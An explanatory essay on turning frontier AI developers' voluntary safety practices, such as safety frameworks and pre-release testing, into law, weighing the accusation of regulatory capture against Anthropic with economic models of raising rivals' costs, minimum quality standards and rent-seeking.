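# Making AI developers' voluntary safety practices law: who pays, and how to tell a fair minimum standard from a cost imposed on rivals

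## The claim, and the practices and laws it concerns

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, many of them have followed safety practices that no law required, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Lawmakers in California, other US states, the US Congress and the European Union have since begun turning some of these practices into legal duties, a process called codification. Some developers have asked for codification, and critics have persistently accused Anthropic in particular of doing so because it wants rules that cost it little and cost its competitors a great deal.

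The accusation rests on the claim that when a voluntary practice becomes law, firms that already follow it pay almost nothing extra, while firms that don't must pay the full cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers have similar products. One spends $10 million on each new model to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publishes the results. Its rival runs no such tests. A legislature then requires both to run tests and publish a report. The first developer pays perhaps $1 million more, for lawyers and records to prove what it did. The rival pays that plus the $10 million for testing and publishing, or $11 million in total.

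For this practice, the first developer is the leader and the rival is the laggard. The labels apply to one practice at a time, since a firm can lead on publishing test results and lag on guarding its models against theft. A firm's added cost is what the law makes it spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. It includes the cost of proving compliance and the risk of fines and lawsuits. The cost shift is the laggard's added cost minus the leader's, which is $10 million here.

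Economists say a firm is "raising rivals' costs" when it profits by making its competitors' costs rise more than its own. Regulatory capture is a broader term for bending regulation to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. A supporter of the law in the example would call it a minimum standard, meaning a legal requirement that every covered firm must meet and any firm may exceed.

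### What developers do voluntarily

Lawmakers have copied the safety framework more directly than any other voluntary practice. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, and people often call all such frameworks scaling policies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) divides these policies into two parts. In the first, the company sets thresholds in advance by naming the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. In the second, it commits to adding that protection when a model reaches a threshold, or to stopping if the protection falls short. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological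 or nuclear weapons.

A framework is of little use without pre-release testing. This testing includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a model to see what it will do. Developers then publish model reports, often called system cards, which describe what a model can do, where it fails and how it performed in the tests.

Governments first collected these practices into a common list in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, preserved in a policy archive as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments, including security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts, and public reports on each system's capabilities and limitations. A law firm's summary from the same week,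 WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming, so even the voluntary pledge partly described what the signatories were already doing.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it would stay below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included the large American companies, Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more firms joined later.

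Signatories kept that promise unevenly. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, showed twelve companies with a published framework, though publishing one does not show how well a company has followed it. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. (IBM and Samsung had published documents of a somewhat different kind.) If a law had then required a published framework, Anthropic and Microsoft would have had very little to do, while Mistral would have had to produce one, although all three had made the same promise.

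### Three duties a law can impose

"Making the practice law" can mean quite different things, and the claim about cost is much better for some of them than for others.

The lightest duty is to have some policy. The cost it shifts is real but small, because a laggard can comply with a short document and a few weeks of staff time. In the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight specify when the company would halt development, and seven state an intention to test in a way that draws out a model's full abilities. All twelve would satisfy a law that requires only a policy.

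A heavier duty is to follow one's own policy. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what to say about them. This duty can therefore burden a leader more than a laggard, which is the opposite of the claim. A leader that has published detailed, demanding promises has given the state many commitments to enforce, while a laggard starting afresh can make few, loosely worded promises. The laggard still has to build a compliance process it never had, but the leader may face greater legal exposure.

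The third duty is to meet a standard that the state sets. In 2026 Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings, with civil penalties for firms that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company cannot avoid a six-month interval or an outside tester by rewriting its own policy. Some rules combine this duty with the others. Under the European Union's code of practice, for example, a developer defines its own tiers of risk, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has already reached.

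The claim is strongest when the state sets the required level, because the laggard then has no cheap way to comply. A leader has every reason to want that level set exactly at its own current practice, where its added cost is close to nothing and the laggard must pay to close the whole gap. But if the state sets the level above what anyone does, the leader pays as well. Who pays therefore depends heavily on where the level sits relative to the proposer's own practice, which general talk about "regulation" tends to leave out.

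### The accusation and Anthropic's answer

Investors were making this charge before there was much law it could apply to. In July 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with a regulatory barrier that only firms with fleets of lawyers could cross (Fortune, 2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has since made the argument more carefully, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol, which brought bootleggers profit and served the Baptists' moral aims. On this account, safety advocates supply the public justification for regulation, and established AI firms benefit when compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms and new entrants. R Street accepts that many of the advocates are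 sincere and says that the alliance need not be cynical. If that is right, showing that the advocates mean well does not answer the charge, and there is little point in arguing about their motives.

The best-known exchange took place in October 2025, prompted by a speech by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged the public to make demands of the companies. He told people anxious about misaligned systems, whose goals diverge from what their makers intend, "Force us to publish details on this." David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded on the social network X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), published by Bloomberg, quoted him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated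 regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

Others took sides, including several with money at stake. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

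Anthropic answered in full on 21 October, through its chief executive. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He also wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that offered no federal rule in their place. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

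The exemption is a good reply to what Sacks wrote, which was about startups. It does not answer the claim about leaders and laggards, because it does not cover a company with revenue above $500 million and no safety framework, and Anthropic competes most directly with companies of that size. A better point in Anthropic's favour, which Amodei did not make, is that according to Nolan it was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also published frameworks and stood to gain from the same cost shift. Either they saw costs in the law that the simple claim leaves out, or the advantage was too small to justify backing it.

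Advocates of open models have a separate grievance, that regulation could favor large technology companies over open developers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and defender of open models, warned against regulating research and development, saying "You create regulatory capture by big tech". When Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder.

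There is a clear way for this worry to come true. Amodei has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw or repair a model, closed developers could comply at little cost, while open ones could not comply at all. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei denied ever having sought a ban on open models and acknowledged that one would shield American labs such as Anthropic from competition. In the same statement, he called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That is closer to a level set by the state than anything in SB 53, so the accusation is better supported now than it was in October 2025.

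Sacks renewed the claim in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would leave models queuing for tests and approval. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers.

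### The opposite reading

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company thus accepted the premise of the accusation against it but drew a different conclusion. It argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A press release on the California State Senate website gives the same rationale: SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

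In the example of the two developers, the leader spends $10 million per model on tests, the laggard spends nothing, and customers may not pay extra for the difference. If the leader would have dropped its tests within a year or so without the law, then after that year the law costs it $11 million a model, the same as the laggard, and there is no cost shift. The cost shift therefore depends on the leader's baseline, which is what it would do without the law and may differ from what it does today. Nobody can observe a baseline directly, and a company lobbying for a law has an interest in saying that competition was about to make it drop its tests.

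A second defence works even if the leader would have carried on testing. If an untested model endangers people who never agreed to the risk, the laggard was saving money at their expense and has no strong complaint when a law stops it. Kahn draws a comparison with food safety rules, which are probably easier for large restaurant chains to meet than for small restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is clearly better off with the rules. The comparison shows that a cost shift can be worth accepting, but not that a given AI rule reduces risk enough to justify one.

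Each reading is true of some possible law, so the argument has to descend to particular ones. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What practice did the law make compulsory, and was the duty to have a policy, to keep to it, or to meet a level set by the state?
2. Which developers already followed the practice?
3. What did the law add for the leaders, and what did it add for the laggards?
4. Did it hold the company that proposed or backed it to anything new?

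## How a mandate divides its cost between leaders and laggards

What a law adds for each developer is mostly arithmetic, once it is clear what the developer would have done without the law. A firm's added cost is:

*(cost of the required level − cost of the baseline) + cost of proof and legal exposure + value of the lost freedom to do less later*

The part in brackets never falls below zero, because a firm that already exceeds a legal minimum does not have to come down to it. The last item in the formula, which is easy to overlook, is the value of the freedom that a law takes away. A firm that runs tests by choice can stop if they prove useless, if money runs short or if a rival pulls ahead, and that freedom is worth something even if the firm would never have used it.

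In this invented example, which leaves the lost freedom aside for now, a practice costs $40 million a year. The leader already spends all of that, the laggard spends $5 million on a thinner version, and proving compliance costs each of them $3 million. A law requiring the full practice would cost the leader an extra $3 million (40 − 40 + 3) and the laggard an extra $38 million (40 − 5 + 3), so the cost shift is $35 million.

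Now suppose competition would have driven the leader's spending down to $20 million. With that as its baseline, the leader's added cost is $23 million. The laggard still pays $38 million, so the cost shift falls to $15 million.

The wording of the law matters at least as much. If it requires only that each firm have a policy and follow it, the laggard can write a lax one that costs $6 million in all to carry out. It then pays 6 − 5 + 3, or $4 million, only slightly more than the leader's $3 million. The leader can even pay more than the laggard. If its spending would have dropped to $20 million but its published policy now binds it to $40 million, it pays $23 million while the laggard pays $4 million. That leader would save money by rewriting its policy, if the law allows it.

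| Invented case ($ million a year) | Leader's added cost | Laggard's added cost | Cost shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| State requires 40; leader would have stayed at 40 | 3 | 38 | 35 |
| State requires 40; leader would have dropped to 20 | 23 | 38 | 15 |
| Each firm follows its own policy; leader would have stayed at 40 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Each firm follows its own policy; leader would have dropped to 20 | 23 | 4 | −19 |
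| State requires 50; leader would have stayed at 40 | 13 | 48 | 35 |

In the last row, the state requires more than either firm does voluntarily, but the cost shift is no larger than at 40, because every dollar required beyond the leader's voluntary practice adds equally to both firms' costs.

The lost freedom to cut spending can be priced in the same rough way. Suppose the leader expects to keep spending $40 million a year but sees a one-in-four chance that it will want to cut to $20 million next year. The option to cut is worth about a quarter of the $20 million saving, or $5 million, which raises the law's cost to the leader from $3 million to $8 million. If the baseline is already $20 million, adding the option's value would count the same loss twice. The laggard loses much less because it was spending only $5 million a year and had little left to cut.

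All of this assumes the practice costs both firms the same. A laggard that must build its first testing team may well pay more than 40, while one that can copy the leader's published methods may pay less.

### When a rival's higher costs become profit

The leader gains from the law only if the law's effect on its rival lets it sell more or charge more. If the laggard absorbs its $38 million cost and keeps selling the same models at the same prices, the leader is $3 million worse off.

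Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, set out the condition for such a gain. Their market has one dominant firm and many small rivals, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The dominant firm serves whatever demand the small firms leave. If the rivals' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The strategy pays if, at the firm's original output, this rise in price exceeds the rise in its own average cost. In symbols:

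ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)]

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in its rivals' marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and η measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1% and raises the rivals' supply by 2%. The right-hand side is then one half, so a law that adds $1 to the rivals' marginal cost benefits the dominant firm as long as it adds less than 50 cents to that firm's average cost. If customers were three times as sensitive to price, the limit would be 25 cents.

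Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs requires no short-run losses and can be profitable even if every rival survives. One of their examples, a mandatory product standard, is close to the accusation against Anthropic. They wrote that such a standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". They also warned that raising costs and prices without raising demand lowers economic welfare. That warning needs adjustment before it applies to AI safety laws, because their measure of welfare counts only firms' profits and customers' gains, and leaves out harm from unsafe products to people who never bought them.

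The condition depends mostly on the rivals' marginal cost, which many AI safety duties barely affect. Testing a model before release is a fixed cost, because the developer pays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Running a safety filter over every conversation raises marginal cost, because the developer pays for each one. A higher marginal cost pushes prices up directly. A higher fixed cost gives a firm that stays in the market no reason to change its price, but it may lead the firm to leave, or not to enter.

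Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that raising fixed costs can be a powerful way to hurt rivals when the market is tight. They also noted that the costs of complying with regulation are typically fixed. In their model, a firm can profit from a rule that raises everyone's fixed costs equally, or even its own by more, if the rule forces a competitor out.

A law that adds the same cost to every firm can still benefit one of them if it drives a rival out, as an invented example with a standard model of competition shows. Before fixed costs, a monopolist would earn $900 million, two firms would earn $400 million each and three would earn $225 million each. Fixed costs are $250 million per firm, so only two firms can operate profitably, and each makes $150 million. A new law then adds $150 million to each firm's fixed costs. If both stay, neither makes a profit. If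 one leaves, the other earns $900 million and pays $400 million in fixed costs, for a profit of $500 million, more than three times what it made before the law. Even if the law added $450 million, the remaining firm would make $200 million, still more than before.

Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival of the firm that pushed for the extra cost should be the one to leave, because it should conclude that a firm planning to leave would never have pushed for that cost. The general condition for this result is that each additional competitor hurts the existing firms less than the one before, which holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms. They also found that a firm can use fixed costs to exclude a somewhat more efficient rival.

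For AI, then, much depends on how large the cost is relative to the laggard. A company that spends billions of dollars on training models will not leave the market over $38 million a year. The firms that might leave are small, so SB 53's revenue exemption answers the charge better than it first appears, because it removes much of the danger that fixed costs pose to competition. Delay could do a large laggard more harm. If a law made it hold back a new model for two months while it built a testing programme, the lost sales could far exceed $38 million, and its customers might not come back.

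Regulation can also benefit a whole industry, even when no firm lags behind the others. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, developed an early model in which firms benefit from a rule that raises marginal costs by more than average costs. Suppose a pollution limit adds $4 to the cost of the last unit a factory makes but only $3 to the average unit. If the price follows the cost of the last unit, it rises by $4, and the factory earns an average of $1 more on each unit it still sells. Salop and Scheffman add that this requires something to keep new firms out and customers who don't cut back much when the price rises. Maloney and McCormick also showed that established firms can gain from environmental rules that prevent entry or that raise some firms' costs more than others'.

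Testing before release, by contrast, raises a developer's average cost but not the cost of serving one more user, so a testing mandate cannot raise profits across the industry in this way. Any profit from the mandate has to come from keeping competitors out or slowing them down.

### Exceeding the rules in order to change them

So far the leader has followed the practice for its own reasons, and the law has come later. Several economists have asked whether a firm might instead adopt a costly practice because it wants the law.

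Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, models this with two firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more per unit. The leader is better at using the clean one, so its extra cost is lower than the laggard's. The government wants what is best for society but does not know how expensive the clean technology is, and it initially thinks the cost is too likely to be high to justify regulation. It would not believe the leader's claim that compliance is cheap, because it knows the leader would gain from regulation whether or not the claim were true. But the leader can use the clean technology in the first period, at its own expense, and the government can infer from this that the cost is low.

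This works only if the leader profits from regulation even though its own costs go up. In Denicolò's main example, where the firms compete on quantity, this requires the laggard's cost per unit to rise by more than twice as much as the leader's.

The outcome depends on how much the firms care about profits after the law. If they care little, nobody exceeds the rules. If they care somewhat more, the leader adopts the clean technology only when it is cheap, and the government regulates exactly when it should. If they care a great deal, the leader sometimes adopts it even when it is expensive, to look like a firm for which it is cheap. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance". The government cannot always tell the difference, so it sometimes regulates when the costs exceed the benefits. In one numerical example, over-overcompliance starts when the period after the law counts for more than 1.65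 times as much as the period before. That threshold is not high, since a law may last for decades and the campaign for it perhaps a year or two.

In defending SB 53, Anthropic said that competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. Without the law, the leader in the model would likewise return to the cheaper, dirty technology in the second period, because using the clean one while the laggard does not would only lose it money. The leader could therefore truthfully make Anthropic's argument while seeking the law to profit from its rival's higher costs. Both explanations can be correct, although people usually offer them as alternatives.

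Denicolò's real-world example is California's tightening of its gasoline rules in the early 1990s. The refiners' trade association opposed the change, but Arco, the largest refiner, supported it. Arco had already developed a cleaner gasoline and asked the state to base the standard on it. A case study by the economist J. Brown, which Denicolò cites, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. That fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence that Arco gained, since concentration can rise for other reasons.

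Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* reaches a similar result by modeling a government that is uncertain about costs and wants to serve the public. In the model, companies act voluntarily to bring on regulation that makes it harder for others to enter the market. Although this resembles regulatory capture, the public is not always worse off, because the government gets a better estimate of compliance costs and a credible commitment that someone will keep producing under the new rule. The model also offers an explanation for why forecasts of compliance costs in environmental policy often turn out too high. If only companies with low costs install the equipment, the costs that regulators later observe will be low.

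Both models depend on the government not knowing something. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models strategic behaviour by firms that hide nothing from the regulator. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways of meeting it, and the regulator then revises the standard in light of what they have achieved. Firms anticipate this revision, so each faces two opposing incentives. Its investment can prompt a tougher standard, which discourages investment by raising the firm's own costs but encourages it by raising its rivals' costs.

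Only the first of these matters to a monopolist, which has no rivals. In Puller's numerical example, the monopolist invests nothing, and the regulator achieves 83% of the improvement in welfare that an ideal planner could. If the regulator could bind itself to a standard in advance, it would achieve 98%. With two equal competitors, even a regulator that cannot bind itself achieves 99%. The desire to raise a rival's costs benefits the public here, because if either firm held back on investment, the other could invest more and bring on a standard that hurts the firm that held back.

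When one firm has a natural advantage, the outcome depends on how large the cost gap is. If the laggard's costs are a little higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the laggard competitive. If they are much higher, the leader invests heavily, the regulator responds with a strict standard, and the laggard leaves the market. If they are higher still, the regulator does not regulate. Puller warns that the results depend on the particular equations and does not try to generalise them, so the percentages are best read as illustrations.

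Puller also looks at what happens when firms can copy one another. In the example with two equal firms, investment falls by half when 40% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, and to zero when 80% does. An AI developer that publishes its testing methods helps laggards comply cheaply, so a developer that wanted a law mainly to burden its competitors would have good reason to keep those methods to itself.

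Two of Puller's cases show how much a firm can make when others cannot copy it. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's regulators research showing that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. That November the state adopted standards that overlapped with key parts of the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. In the other case, which involved no such concealment, DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, while smaller producers were far behind. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Puller quotes the head of the United Nations Environment Programme on the negotiations: "It was all who was going to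 gain an edge over who".

Even if that is right about DuPont's motives, it is not an argument against the treaty, because CFCs were damaging the ozone layer no matter who sold the substitutes.

### When the law takes away the leader's advantage

In Puller's model, customers are indifferent to the standard, which only protects outsiders. If they instead cared about it and would pay more for a better product, the leader could also lose its quality advantage over its competitor under the law, a loss the added-cost formula leaves out.

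Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied a market in which firms choose both quality and price, and higher quality brings higher fixed costs. Without a standard, the firms keep their products well apart in quality to limit price competition. A minimum standard forces the low-quality sellers to improve. The high-quality sellers already meet the standard, but they also improve their products to restore some of the gap. Because the gap remains narrower than before, price competition intensifies, quality-adjusted prices fall, and every consumer is better off, including those who already bought the better product.

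This is close to the reverse of raising rivals' costs. The leader already meets the law's requirements, yet it ends up spending more on quality and facing a tougher competitor. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) likewise found that a standard brings products closer together in quality and lowers the industry's total profits. But the low-quality firm tends to gain when firms compete on price, according to a survey of this research in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009). The standard commits that firm to a better product than it would have chosen alone.

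If firms compete on quantity, so that each decides how much to produce and the market sets the price, both lose. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then reduces total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver work through a version of this case in which the leader's quality starts out almost three times as high as the laggard's. Their formulas imply that a standard one-third above the laggard's chosen quality would cut the leader's profit by about a fifth and the laggard's by about a tenth. The leader loses the larger share although it was already far above the standard. (Like Salop and Scheffman's measure, the welfare figure leaves out harm to outsiders, so it says little about a safety rule whose purpose is to protect them.)

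These results depend on their assumptions. In *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, Farzin and Akao (2013) assumed that firms have different costs of quality. They found that an intermediate standard can benefit the high-cost firm while the low-cost firm reduces its quality and loses profits.

Whether a safety law helps or hurts a leading AI developer therefore depends partly on whether its customers pay for the practice the law requires. A bank may well pay extra for a model that is hard to manipulate or that keeps its data secure, so a law that brought every competitor up to that level would remove one of the leader's selling points. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims would mostly be other people. The economic models that assume indifferent customers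 fit such tests better, and the leader loses little when others catch up. Most practices in frontier safety laws are of this kind, which favours the critics' account. But a developer that sells itself to businesses as the safe choice may value its general reputation for caution, and a law that gives everyone similar paperwork could make that reputation less distinctive.

Leaders can also influence how strict the standard is. In a model by Lutz and colleagues, a high-quality firm can commit to its quality before the government acts. The government then has to take that quality as settled, so it sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. In Denicolò's model, an early move instead prompts regulation, because the government learns from it that compliance is cheap. A legislature that copies what the leading developers already do, on the ground that they have shown it to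 be feasible, runs some risk of both effects. It may learn that a practice is affordable and then set the standard at the level the leaders happened to choose.

### Who must meet the floor, and how high it is

These models come from environmental and product regulation, and they treat each product as the work of one firm. But AI products often have at least two makers, such as a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for hospitals or law firms. A law can place its duty on either company or on both.

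Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. The government sets a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist company, or both. The general developer then invests in the model's performance and safety. The specialist builds on that model, invests further and brings the product to market, and the two companies share the revenue. Either can decline to take part if it would lose money on the product. Customers pay more for both performance and safety, so the companies invest in some safety even without a law.

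A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety while shifting its whole cost to the specialist. In the paper's simplest example, with no law, the general developer brings safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The model's equations imply that the general developer will stop investing in safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything. The specialist then does only the minimum, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The specialist's spending on safety rises from about 0.06 to 0.16, while the general developer's falls from about 0.06 to nothing.

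Laufer and colleagues call this "backfiring" and prove that it can happen across a broad class of cases, provided that both companies would have invested in safety and performance without the law. It happens only when the minimum is at or below the level the product would have reached anyway, and never when the law covers the general developer alone. This is a concern for codification, which often sets the minimum at or near what leading firms already do.

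Stricter rules on both companies can do much better. In the same example, if the general developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies make more money than they did without a law. Each was underinvesting because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half of the resulting revenue. Promising each other to do more would not have worked, because the specialist moves last and would have broken its promise, and the general developer knows that. The law makes the promises binding. This is a more respectable reason for a company to ask for regulation than raising a rival's costs, although it too depends on customers who will pay for safety.

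The model has only one general developer, so it cannot show how a law would divide costs between competitors such as Anthropic and xAI. It does show that costs can move along the supply chain as well as between rivals. A general developer could gain from a law that exempted its own AI models but set a low minimum standard for the companies that build on them. SB 53 and the European code place their main duties on general developers, and the model predicts no backfiring from rules placed there.

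## How to tell a legitimate minimum standard from a cost imposed on rivals

Good laws and bad ones can both cost a laggard more than a leader. In the invented case, a law adds $3 million a year to the leader's costs and $38 million to the laggard's. Suppose the laggard's thinly tested model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping cause a disaster that costs outsiders $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If full testing halved that chance, the law would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year for a total added cost of $41 million. If testing cut the chance by only 1%, the law would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year at the same cost. The laggard's added cost exceeds the leader's by $35 million either way, so that difference can't show whether the law is good.

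### Who was paying before the law

If testing works, the public was in effect subsidising the laggard's low costs by bearing the risk. Ending that subsidy costs the laggard money but doesn't wrong it, just as a law against dumping waste in a river doesn't wrong the factory upstream. If testing does almost nothing, there was no subsidy, and the law makes a competitor spend $38 million to protect hardly anyone.

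Much of the quarrel over codification is about which baseline to use when measuring costs. Critics tend to start from the market as it was just before the law, so every new cost looks like an imposition. Defenders start from a world in which firms pay for the harm they cause, and they see the market before the law as distorted. The critics' baseline is not a natural one, because there was never general agreement that factories were free to pollute until a legislature acted. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, recalls that judges applying the common law, the rules that courts build up case by case, "actually shut down polluters" before federal statutes took over.

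The defenders' argument applies to a laggard only to the extent that its own model is dangerous. A firm with a much weaker model saves the same money by skipping the tests but exposes the public to much less risk. The argument also justifies requiring only the cheapest adequate way of removing the risk. If the laggard could protect the public equally well for $20 million a year, a law requiring it to copy the leader's $40 million programme would waste the other $20 million.

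The R Street Institute would rather leave the matter to private arrangements, such as voluntary standards bodies and insurers. It reasons that users will abandon a standard-setter whose assurances prove worthless. That may work when the people harmed are users. But the outsiders in this example aren't users, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and an insurer will consider harm to them only to the extent that a court would make the developer pay for it.

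### Who would pay to have the law passed

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, tried to distinguish rules that correct a market failure, such as harm to outsiders, from rules that firms obtain by rent-seeking, which is the pursuit of profit through government favours. They asked how much each side would pay to get a rule or stop it.

In their model, one group of firms gains from a proposed rule and another loses. Each is willing to spend up to the amount it has at stake, on lobbying, lawsuits, expert reports and campaign contributions. If the higher bidder wins, the rule passes only when

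*vA + vB > 0*

where *vA* is the change in the sponsors' profits and *vB*, a negative number, is the change in their opponents'. In other words, the rule passes only if it raises the profits of the industry as a whole.

The testing law fails this condition badly. The leader loses $3 million and the laggard $38 million, so neither would bid for it. Even if the law also moved $20 million of profit from the laggard to the leader as customers switched, the leader would gain $17 million and the laggard would lose $58 million. The result is different when a firm leaves the market. In the earlier example, two firms each make $150 million until a higher fixed cost drives one of them out, and the survivor's profit rises to $500 million. The survivor gains $350 million and the other firm loses $150 million, so the survivor can easily outbid its rival. Customers pay for this because they now face a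 monopoly.

By this reasoning, the leader is unlikely to have bought a law that merely costs a large laggard some money, and much more likely to have bought one that removes competitors. Salop and colleagues add that potential entrants are the cheapest competitors to remove. An established firm will fight hard to protect the money it has already sunk into the business. A potential entrant has less to lose and so bids less, although keeping it out is worth just as much to the sponsor.

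The cost of winning also affects which rule a sponsor asks for. Salop and colleagues compare a rule that would bring its sponsors 100 and cost their opponents 80 with one that would bring the sponsors 90 and cost their opponents 50. If the sponsors can win just by threatening to outspend the other side, they will choose the first rule. If they must spend as much as their opponents stand to lose, they will choose the second, because it leaves them 40 rather than 20.

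The analysis assumes that firms organise perfectly and that consumers don't organise at all. In practice, laggards may each wait for another to pay for the lobbying, and a leader could then win with a smaller stake. A more serious problem for AI is that the people a safety law protects don't bid either, so the version of the testing law that prevents $50 million of harm would lose this auction just as surely as the useless version.

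Salop and colleagues cautioned that their method could not establish whether a rule was good or bad. If a rule could not plausibly have raised its sponsors' profits, rent-seeking does not explain it, but the rule may still be a bad one. A rule that enriches some producers can still help the public. Salop and colleagues also acknowledged that economists had done very little empirical testing of the two explanations.

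### Moral and commercial allies

The people a law protects seldom lobby for it, but advocates often do so on their behalf. After joining the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, Bruce Yandle noticed how useful such advocates could be to industry. Yandle (1983) recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that, to his surprise, many regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

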